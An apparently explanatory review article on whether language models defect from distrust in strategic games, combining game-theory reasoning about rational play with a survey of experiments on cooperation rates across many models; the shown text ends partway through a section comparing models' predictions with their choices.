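# Do Language Models Distrust Others by Default? Caution and Defection in Strategic Games Compared with Rational Play

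## What would a rational player do, and when does defecting show distrust?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Companies increasingly use these models as agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people, sometimes with another company's agent. To study how models behave in such dealings, researchers have them play games that economists have long used with human volunteers. In most of these games, a player can cooperate, by taking the action that benefits both players if both take it, or defect, by protecting or enriching itself at the other's expense. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player cooperates, ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent across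 25 models.

The low figures don't necessarily show distrust. A model's default stance is what it does in a strategic setting when the prompt gives it no character, no goal beyond the payoffs and no information about the other player. Distrust is the belief that the other player is unlikely to cooperate. A model's actions reveal this belief only in games where a different belief would have led it to act differently, and some of the most popular games don't meet that condition.

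### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only light sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would rather both stay silent than both confess.

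Experimenters replace the years in prison with points or money. In Affonso's version, which uses the usual numbers, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and the only one in this game is for both players to defect.

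A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what that player believes the other will do. If the player believes the other will cooperate with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1. Defecting therefore earns q + 1 more, so it is the better choice whatever the player believes. With these payoffs, the advantage of defecting grows with trust, from 1 point when the player is sure the other will defect to 2 points when the player is sure the other will cooperate. So when a model defects in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an observer can't tell from that choice whether it expected the other player to defect.

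Cooperation does not prove trust either. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes a player who values an outcome at (1 − α) times their own payoff plus α times their partner's. In the dilemma above, such a player cooperates whatever they expect their partner to do if α exceeds 0.4, because cooperating is then worth more than defecting both against a cooperator (3 versus 5(1 − α)) and against a defector (5α versus 1).

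The case for defecting assumes that the two players choose independently, an assumption that can fail with language models. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a model plays a copy of itself with the same weights and prompt. Each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Both copies cooperate with the same probability, x, and each has an expected payoff of x, so the best policy for the pair is always to cooperate. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, still recommends defecting, because neither copy's move causes the other's. Philosophers have not settled which reasoning is right. In an experiment, though, a model that knows it is facing its own copy has a reason to cooperate that has nothing to do with trusting strangers.

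### Games in which belief matters, and games in which it does not

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Players contribute points to a pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it out equally. With four players, 10 points each and a pool that doubles, a player gets back only half a point for every point contributed, so keeping everything is the dominant strategy. If all four contribute everything, they end with 20 each, while a lone free rider ends with 25 and leaves the others with 15. Free riding, like defecting in the two-player dilemma, therefore doesn't show what a player expects the others to do.

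The order of the payoffs affects what a player's choice reveals. In a harmony game, a player scores more by cooperating, whatever the other player does. In a stag hunt, also known as an assurance game, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too, and a safe option is best if not. In the story behind the name, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can gather mushrooms alone. The table gives one player's points in an example of each game.

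| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperates, other defects | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Defects, other cooperates | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, joint hunting and joint gathering, and everyone prefers the hunt. But Gold and Colman (2018) observe in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that standard game theory cannot explain why players would select the outcome that is best for all of them. A player who expects the other to gather should gather too, so the rational choice depends on how likely the player thinks the other is to hunt. Suppose that gathering yields 1, a successful joint hunt yields 1 + L, and a failed one yields nothing. Hunting then has the higher expected payoff when the chance of success exceeds 1/(1 +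 L).

If success pays double the safe amount, joining requires at least a 50 percent chance of success. The threshold rises to two thirds if success pays 50 percent more than the safe amount, and to 91 percent if it pays 10 percent more. A player who refuses in that last case may well think the partner will probably join. When several partners must all join, the player needs more confidence in each one. With a 50 percent bonus and three partners who decide independently, the player must be about 87 percent sure of each. Refusing shows that the player's confidence was below the threshold, which may be high.

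The threshold also determines which equilibrium of a stag hunt is risk-dominant, meaning the one that suits a player who thinks the other's two moves are equally likely. The safe option, gathering, is risk-dominant if the threshold is above one half, and hunting is if the threshold is below it. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses the two labels.) Peysakhovich and Lerer also show what happens when players revise their beliefs after each round. If both players' initial confidence that the other will hunt is above the threshold, they hunt, see each other hunt, and grow more confident. If both start below it, they gather and grow more doubtful. A pair can therefore stay cautious permanently because of their initial beliefs, even if neither player has ever betrayed the other.

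In the trust game, a rational sender's choice depends on how much they expect the receiver to return. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) uses the usual form, in which a sender and a receiver start with ten dollars each. The sender passes on some share of the ten, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If the receiver returns a fraction r of the tripled sum, each dollar sent brings back 3r dollars, so the sender profits when r is more than one third.

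In a single trust game, a purely selfish receiver returns nothing, because the money has already arrived. A sender who foresees this sends nothing. Reasoning from the last move back to the first in this way is called backward induction, and it makes zero the equilibrium amount. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested sender's choice depends on what they believe the other player will do. A self-interested sender who keeps the ten dollars does expect a poor return, but that expectation may come from a textbook assumption that receivers are selfish rather than from any particular suspicion.

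### What repetition changes

Most experiments with models repeat the game, so defecting in one round can hurt a player in later ones. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, nothing they do in it can affect later play, so a self-interested player defects there. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in the ninth round brings no later benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts defection throughout. People do not fully follow this prediction. According to Affonso, human cooperation in such games declines gradually, to 10 to 20 percent in the final round.

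The induction also depends on each player being confident that the other reasons the same way. Suppose instead that the partner has probability p of being a conditional cooperator, who cooperates until the first betrayal and then always defects, and is otherwise a constant defector. A player could plan to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, switching to defection at once if the partner defects. This plan earns 32 points against the conditional cooperator and 9 against the constant defector, while defecting from the start earns 14 and 10. Opening with cooperation is better when 19p exceeds 1, or when p is above about 5 percent. A self-interested player who defects in round one of a ten-round game has therefore more or less ruled out that the partner is a conditional cooperator.

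When the end is uncertain, there is no last round from which to reason backward. The folk theorem, a family of results about such games, shows that if players are patient enough, or another round is likely enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any feasible division of the gains that gives each player more than they could secure alone. Cooperation in every round is one such outcome. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however long the game, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with someone who always defects. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of the experimental literature, report a standing criticism that the theory doesn't predict whether patient players will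 cooperate or defect, since it allows both.

So equilibrium alone cannot show that a defecting model is irrational, but expected payoffs can help us judge. One example is a game with the same two possible partners and a 99 percent chance of another round after each one, so that it lasts 100 rounds on average. We can compare always defecting with a cautious plan that starts by cooperating, continues as long as the partner cooperates, and defects for good after a betrayal.

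Against the conditional cooperator, the cautious plan earns 3 points a round, or 300 in total, while constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 104 in total. Against the constant defector, the cautious plan earns nothing in the opening round and 99 points in total, while constant defection earns 100. If p is the probability of facing the conditional cooperator, the cautious plan gains 196 points over constant defection with probability p and loses 1 point with probability 1 − p. It has the higher expected score when 196p is greater than 1 − p, so p need only exceed about 0.5 percent.

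If the chance of another round is d, the same comparison gives a threshold of (1 − d)/(3d − 1), which falls quickly as the game gets longer.

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Probability of a conditional cooperator needed to justify opening with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 75% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 10 | 5.9% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.5% |

Ordinary wariness cannot explain a first-round defection in the last row, where even a player who believed that 95% of strangers would never cooperate would still start by cooperating. A player who defects there must have some other reason, either failing to take in the length of the game or following a rule that ignores it. These figures depend on which partners the player has in mind. Trust could also lead a player to defect, since someone who expected the partner to cooperate no matter what would defect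 in every round and collect 5 points each time.

### Four routes to the same move

At least three processes could lead a model to defect. A self-interested model chooses the best response to what it expects the other player to do, and in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that means defecting even if it expects cooperation. A distrustful model expects the other player to defect, so it defects in any game where the best choice depends on that expectation. A model averse to the worst outcome chooses the action whose worst result is least bad, giving little or no weight to how likely that result is. Li and colleagues cite research showing a similar tendency in people, whose fear of betrayal reduces trusting behavior.

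The remaining possibility is that a player defects as a learned response to familiar wording, with no calculation and no opinion about the partner. This matters more for language models than for people, because the Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks and a model may have read the sentence "the rational choice is to defect" many times in training. Affonso guards against this by labeling the options with arbitrary letters, such as J and F, and leaving out the words "cooperate" and "defect". However, a model could still recognize the game from its well-known payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

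In a single round of the dilemma, all four routes lead to defection, but in other games they can lead to different choices. The table below assumes a self-interested player and takes aversion to the worst outcome in its extreme form. For "calculation", it also assumes that the player has a reasonably hopeful view of strangers. The stag hunt in the table is the version with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0.

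| Route | Dilemma with a 99% chance of another round | Stag hunt, partner unknown | Stag hunt, partner hunts 90% of the time | Harmony game in the dilemma's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Distrust | Cooperates, unless belief is below 0.5% | Defects | Cooperates, if it accepts the figure | Cooperates |
| Aversion to the worst outcome | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
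| Learned response to wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Defects |

The harmony game is the clearest test for a learned response. Cooperating pays more whatever a player believes about the partner, and its worst outcome is also better, so neither distrust nor extreme caution can explain defecting. An experimenter would still have to rule out misreading and a wish to finish ahead of the partner, since a lone defector in that game gets 3 points and the cooperator gets 1. The experimenter can also keep a game's payoffs and change its story. A player who is calculating should make the same choice whether the prompt describes prisoners or fishing quotas.

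To separate distrust from other reasons for defecting, an experimenter has to measure or control what the player believes the other will do. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured this belief in people in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. Participants chose between options labeled A and B and also gave the likelihood, from 0 to 100 percent, that the other person would choose A. The experimenters randomized which question came first and which letter stood for cooperation. From a player's stated belief and the payoffs, an experimenter can compute the best response and check whether the player chose it. If a model reports an 80 percent chance of cooperation but still gathers mushrooms in the stag hunt above, it is not acting on distrust, provided the report is sincere.

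Researchers can control what a player believes about its partner by giving it a partner whose behavior is fixed and discoverable. Li and colleagues had models send money, over ten rounds, to a programmed receiver that always returned 0, 50 or 100 percent of the tripled sum. A sender who wants money should send nothing to the first kind of receiver and everything to the other two. They told OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, to maximize profit. It earned the theoretical maximum against the receiver that returned nothing, but only a third of the maximum against the one that returned everything, the same amount a sender would earn by never sending. In a transcript excerpt, the model treated the ten-round game as a single round and deduced that the receiver's "dominant strategy is to return nothing."

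That is an expectation of betrayal, but the model derived it from the receiver's incentives before the receiver had done anything. A sender who never sends anything also can't learn what the receiver would have returned. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, considered the same argument in its transcript and then chose to test the receiver with a small amount, which is the choice that follows from the thresholds for repeated play. Both models had explicit instructions to maximize profit, so the comparison is more useful for designing tests than for learning either model's default stance.

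Trust games need one more control, because senders may give money out of generosity rather than trust. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older experiment with online participants in the United States and included a version in which the receiver could not send anything back. People sent less in that version than in the ordinary game. The difference between the two amounts is a better measure of trust than the total sent, which also reflects concern for the other person. Similarly, a model that sends little may be ungenerous rather than distrustful.

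### How people play

Models can also be compared with human players, whose behavior is far from rational play. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in single-round dilemmas, a figure Affonso takes from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-study of 96 experiments with more than 3,500 participants. In public goods games, players contribute an average of 37.7 percent of what they have. In trust games, senders pass on about half of their money and receivers return about 37 percent of the tripled sum, so senders get back roughly $1.11 for each dollar sent. A sender who trusts an average stranger therefore makes a small profit, but would lose money if the receiver were slightly less generous than average.

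People's choices also follow their beliefs in a way that a money-maximizer's would not. In the experiment by Gächter and colleagues in which 1,609 people each played once, the chance of cooperating was about 57 percentage points higher for people fully confident that the other player would cooperate than for people who expected no cooperation. Many people seem willing to cooperate if they think the other person will. A person who defects in a one-shot dilemma is therefore somewhat more likely to be distrustful, even though defecting pays more at every level of trust. We would need to test whether the same link holds in language models, because assuming it from the human case would beg the question of whether they are distrustful at all.

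Economists disagree about why people fail to cooperate. Mengel found that the risk of being the only one to cooperate best explains differences in cooperation between one-shot games, and in an article for the LSE she attributed most failures to cooperate to fear of exploitation and fewer to greed. Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed her data using only the games in which defecting strictly dominates and joint cooperation yields the largest total, and the effect of risk was no longer significant. Their own experiments, which varied risk, temptation and the gains from cooperation separately, also found no significant effect of risk. Cooperation rose with the gap between what two cooperators earn and what two defectors earn. These controlled experiments are the better evidence for standard dilemmas, and they count against the idea that people respond mainly to fear of exploitation.

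The 37 percent is an average over very different games and procedures, so a model with a higher or lower rate has not necessarily departed from human behavior. Across the eight payoff tables that Gächter and colleagues used, cooperation ranged from 28 to 64 percent. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reproduces figures from an earlier laboratory study: 9 to 10 percent in one-shot games, 21 percent in games of exactly four rounds, and 38 percent in games that lasted four rounds on average with no fixed end. Results in trust games vary too. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depends on whether the counterpart is simulated, which complicates comparisons between people playing people and models playing programs.

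Experience accounts for much of the spread, because people move toward what the incentives favor as they play more games. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled more than 157,000 choices by 2,415 people and estimated first-round cooperation for one set of payoffs. When the chance of another round is only about 10 percent, cooperation falls from 49 percent in a person's first game to 20 percent by the fifteenth. When the chance is about 90 percent, it rises from 62 to 81 percent. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, which reports an experiment of their own, also found that cooperation falls to low levels with practice when no equilibrium can support it. A model on its first move has no earlier games to go on, but its training text covers the theory that most volunteers learn only by playing, so it is unclear whether its cooperation rate should match that of people in their first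 game or their fifteenth.

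## Do language models start out distrustful?

Most of the language models that researchers have tested start by cooperating when the prompt gives them no character to play and no information about their partner. The clearest exceptions are small models: OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. These usually defect from the first round of repeated games onward, although a self-interested player with ordinary expectations of a stranger would earn more in a repeated dilemma by cooperating until near the end. Many other models cooperate more than a self-interested player would, either in a final round or in games too short for them to benefit from cooperating.

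### The largest comparison

Affonso tested models from seven developers in 38 games. In most games, the prompt describes the payoffs in words, states that the game lasts ten rounds and lists both players' moves in each earlier round. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool ten games, though Affonso sometimes labels them Prisoner's Dilemma rates. The ten are four versions of the dilemma, three public goods games, and one game each about a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar worth visiting only when it is not crowded.

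The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Nine larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only the programs, and only once per pairing. The mix of opponents affects the averages because a model that responds to its partner will cooperate less when it meets more defectors. In rounds after the first, Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72 percent of the time, and GPT-5 Nano's only 31 percent, perhaps partly because GPT-5 Nano's own defections provoked them. Against the same moves, tit-for-tat would have cooperated in 75 percent of rounds in Opus 4.6's games and 38 percent in GPT-5 Nano's. Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated far less than tit-for-tat would have.

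A model's first move is a better measure of its default stance because the model has not yet seen its partner act. Affonso publishes first-round rates for nine models. For the others, the rate can be calculated from the overall average and the rates after a partner's cooperation or defection, since each game has ten rounds. The table marks these calculated rates with "about". For the nine published models, the same calculation comes within about a point of Affonso's figures.

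| Model | First round | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 100% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 87% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 35.7% |
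| GPT-5.3 | about 60% | 34.0% | 1.8% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 29% | 50.7% | 22.8% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 26% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | about 16% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

By this measure, 16 of the 25 models cooperated in more than half of their opening rounds. GPT-5.4 cooperated in slightly under half of all rounds, but in nearly nine out of ten opening rounds.

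GPT-5 Nano is the strongest candidate for a distrustful model. In a ten-round dilemma with the usual payoffs, defecting in every round makes sense only for a player who puts the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator below about 5 percent. Such a distrustful player might be expected to reconsider after seeing a partner cooperate, but GPT-5 Nano almost never did. This suggests that it follows a fixed rule but doesn't prove it, because a self-interested player might also keep exploiting a partner who continues to cooperate with a defector. In its written explanations, GPT-5 Nano uses the word "equilibrium" three times as often as Opus 4.6 does and "trust" less than a tenth as often, which also fits a textbook rule.

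Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they cooperated less than 3 percent of the time right after a defection. But tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either, and it resumes cooperating as soon as its partner does. To detect a grudge, an experimenter would need to check whether the model keeps defecting after its partner has gone back to cooperating.

### What happens in the last round

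In the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested player defects regardless of what they expect the other player to do. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56 to 59 percent of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 percent of ninth rounds but never in the tenth and last, and GPT-4.1 dropped from 47 to 1.5 percent between the same two rounds. GPT-5 Nano cooperated at most 3 percent of the time in every round. People cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds, less often than the Claude models but more often than Gemini 3 Pro.

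Of the three patterns, Gemini's is the closest to what a self-interested player would do against a mixture of partners, and it requires no distrust. The Claude pattern is more generous than self-interested play. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. However, defecting in the last round takes only one step of that reasoning, which is to notice that no rounds remain.

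Not every large Claude model fits the pattern. Sonnet 4.5's rate dropped from 61 percent in the ninth round to 32 percent in the tenth. The figures for the nine larger models are imprecise, because each is based on 56 to 90 games. Opus 4.6, for example, has an overall rate of 71.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 64 to 79 percent.

### Developers and generations

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability, and attributes the differences to how each company trains its models. The published rates give this only modest support. Developer accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in the 25 models' cooperation rates, but dividing the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average. Rates also vary widely within a company, from 1.5 to 53.7 percent among OpenAI's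 models and from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's.

Anthropic's models are more alike. Its four large models have cooperation rates between 69 and 72 percent, and its two small ones, both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, have rates of 39 and 40 percent. Affonso takes this gap as a sign that cooperation grows with capability. But the Haiku models also faced tougher opponents. In about half of the rounds after the first, their opponent had defected in the previous round. Right after an opponent cooperated, the standard Haiku model cooperated 68.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 92.8 percent of the time, so the gap is smaller but remains when the opponent's last move is the same.

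Even a strong link with the developer would not show that training was the cause. Companies' models differ in data, size and design as well as in the later training that turns them into assistants, and Affonso did not vary any of these separately. Affonso also acknowledges that observational data cannot identify the mechanism.

Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's models fell 33-fold across generations, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but this compares a Mini model with a Nano model, which is a smaller type. Cooperation did decline within each type, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 percent over three generations of Mini models and from 15.1 to 1.5 percent over two generations of Nano models. OpenAI's larger models show no steady decline, with GPT-4.1 at 53.7 percent, GPT-5.3 at 23.0 and GPT-5.4 at 48.4. At Google, cooperation rose across the cheaper Flash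 models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

Rates differ so much between versions that one model's rate is a poor guide to its successor's. The newest commercial models in this section's experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results may not hold for models released in the second half of 2026.

### Other experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma

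The full-sized GPT-5 is much more cooperative than the smaller GPT-5 models. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. The prompt described several rounds with "another agent", with the usual payoffs and options named L and R. They asked each model 50 times for its opening move, and 50 times for its reply to each possible result of the previous round. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with cooperation 41 times, and the other four models did so every time. After a round in which only the partner had defected, every model always defected except Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated 13 times out of 50.

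In this prompt, L always meant cooperation and came first, so a preference for the first option would look like cooperation. That preference can't explain all of the models' choices, because the same models switched to R after a partner exploited them. But the setting evidently matters, since Llama 3.3 70B opened with cooperation every time here but in only about a quarter of Affonso's games, which used randomly chosen letters, covered other dilemmas and allowed the model's answers to vary more.

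Some of these models cooperate more than self-interest justifies. After being exploited, Claude Sonnet 4 defects once and then returns to cooperation. A partner who always defected against it would alternate between earning 5 points and 1 point, averaging 3 per round, the same as under steady cooperation. If the game might end after any round, that partner can expect to earn slightly more than by cooperating, because the 5-point round comes first.

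Pal and colleagues also told the models how likely the game was to end after each round. Even when that chance was 50 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B opened with cooperation every time. With the usual payoffs, a self-interested player gains nothing by cooperating in a game this short, even against a partner certain to reciprocate. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with cooperation less often as the expected game became shorter, the direction theory predicts. When the models played one another for exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no other round. The other four models cooperated throughout.

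These results describe models with no stated goal. When the researchers added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected almost every time. A prompt that sets a goal therefore doesn't measure the default stance. This limits what we can learn about that stance from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), because the models were told to maximize their total score. The moves were also labeled C and D, as in many textbooks.

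Their tournaments do show how models respond to a game's expected length. Each of the main ones began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Over five phases, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. When each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after every round, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 88 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85 percent. When the chance was 75 percent, GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate rose to 96 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to 2 percent.

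When a match has a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.33 rounds on average. Against a partner certain to reciprocate, a cooperator can expect 4 points and a constant defector 5.33, so defecting is better however much the player trusts the partner. Gemini 2.5 Flash's defections match this calculation. The explanation for one of its rare cooperative moves mistakenly put the average length at four rounds. GPT-4o Mini, by contrast, departed from self-interested play. By the third phase its copies had disappeared, while Gemini's had grown from 2 to 8 and later reached 16. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so a repeat might give different numbers.

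Models with freely available weights also tend to cooperate more than people. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, matched their prompts to earlier experiments with human players. In one version, the partner changed between rounds, so cooperating could not earn a later reward from the same partner. People cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, and several models more than 80 percent.

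Older models also varied. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had models play 100-round games against opponents that defected at random, some rarely and some often. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30 percent of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. None of the three tended to defect first. Constant defection would have earned the most because the opponents' moves did not depend on the model's, but the models could not have known this at the start.

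In the experiments reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 started out cooperating and never defected against a program that always cooperated. Against a program that defected only in the first of ten rounds, it never cooperated again after that round. When the researchers told it in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points against such a partner. Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, defected in nine of ten rounds even against the program that always cooperated, so not all Claude models have been as cooperative as the recent ones.

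The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes language models as "surprisingly cooperative" in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That description is reasonable for many models, old and new, but not for Claude 2 or GPT-5 Nano.

### Stag hunts and trust games

Stag hunts are a better test of distrust than the dilemma, and Affonso included two. In the standard version, each player gets 4 points if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets nothing and the gatherer gets 3. A self-interested player should hunt if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to hunt. In the riskier version, the threshold is three quarters.

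For these games, Affonso reports only how often the two players made the same choice. Two players who both gather out of caution get the same score as two who both hunt. The models' scores of 0.62 to 0.85 for coordination games therefore don't show which models expected cooperation.

Affonso's results for chicken are easier to interpret. In this game, two players each swerve or go straight, and the worst outcome is when both go straight. On an index of how often a model took the risky option, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09. Since 16 models usually opened with cooperation in the other games, at least 11 must have done so while also strongly preferring safety in chicken. A model that plays safe in chicken evidently doesn't always defect in a dilemma.

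In the trust games, scores on Affonso's 0-to-1 index of trusting behavior ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 Nano's score is consistent with distrust, but also with the textbook assumption that every receiver is selfish. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in only a fifth of rounds in the dilemmas but was fairly trusting in the trust games, where it scored 0.59, above the average for any other developer's models.

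The amount a sender passes on measures trust, and the amount the receiver returns measures trustworthiness. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard with 82 women who had played similar games in a laboratory. When assigned no character, all three chatbots sent about half of their points in a single-round game, as the women did. As receivers, they returned 23 to 32 percent of everything they held, compared with 17 percent for the women. A sender who passed on all 12 points would get back about 8 at the women's rate and up to 15 at the chatbots' highest rate.

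Over six rounds, the chatbots' trust did not match their trustworthiness. Claude opened by sending more than 60 percent, similar to the women, but returned much less than they did. ChatGPT-4 sent less than the women and returned more. The chatbots also adjusted far less to their partners. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, the women sent about 14 points more in the next round, while the chatbots showed no such increase. The tests date from late 2023 and early 2024, and each query asked a chatbot to play many games against itself. Since the chatbot was not facing a stranger, the results are weaker evidence of trust than their similarity to human results suggests.

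Li and colleagues gave every sender an objective, so their experiment cannot measure a default either, but it does show how much trust can change with the goal. When told to maximize profit, OpenAI's o3-mini earned 40 percent of the possible maximum from a receiver that returned everything, compared with 96 percent when told to be helpful. If the model had a fixed expectation of betrayal, it should have sent little in both cases, unless the helpful version sent money out of generosity.

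Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured models' expectations more directly in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. They showed each of 20 models five past exchanges from a trust game and asked what share the next receiver would return. They used the answer to generate five new exchanges, showed these to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. Because each step passes on only five exchanges, the answers drift toward the model's initial expectation. Runs that started from return rates between 10 and 90 percent converged, usually within 20 steps.

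People return 37.2 percent on average, and GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to that figure. GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast expected less. A sender breaks even when the receiver returns one third, so a model that expects a return just four percentage points below the human average would expect to lose money by sending it. A model could therefore keep its money while being only slightly too pessimistic about people.

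GPT-4.1's results also show that a model can have a realistic view of others and still defect. In Affonso's games, it cooperated in 90 percent of first rounds and almost never in the last. The comparison is indirect, though, because Yan and colleagues asked the models to act as a researcher and predict how other players would treat each other, and a model might expect something different from its own partner.

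## When a model defects, does it expect betrayal?

Some defecting models expect betrayal and others don't. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini defected in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted that most other players would defect too. GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of a repeated dilemma even against partners it expected to cooperate. A DeepSeek reasoning model defected almost every time once it concluded that its partner would cooperate no matter what. Separate experiments measured GPT-4.1's expectations and its moves, so they could not show whether it expects betrayal when it defects. Studies that record both in the same game give firmer answers.

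### Predictions and choices side by side

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used a sequential dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. They asked each model what it would do when moving first, when replying to cooperation and when replying to defection. They also asked it what percentage of the other participants would cooperate in each position. The table averages results across six sets of payoffs, and its human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

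| Player | | Moving first | Replying to cooperation | Replying to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Cooperated | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| | Expected of others | 33% | 28% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | Cooperated | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| | Expected of others | 53% | 67% | 33% |
| o3-mini | Cooperated | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| | Expected of others | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| o4-mini | Cooperated | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| | Expected of others | 18% | 14% | 12% |

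People expected others to behave roughly as they did. GPT-4o almost always opened by cooperating, but expected only about half of the other participants to do so.

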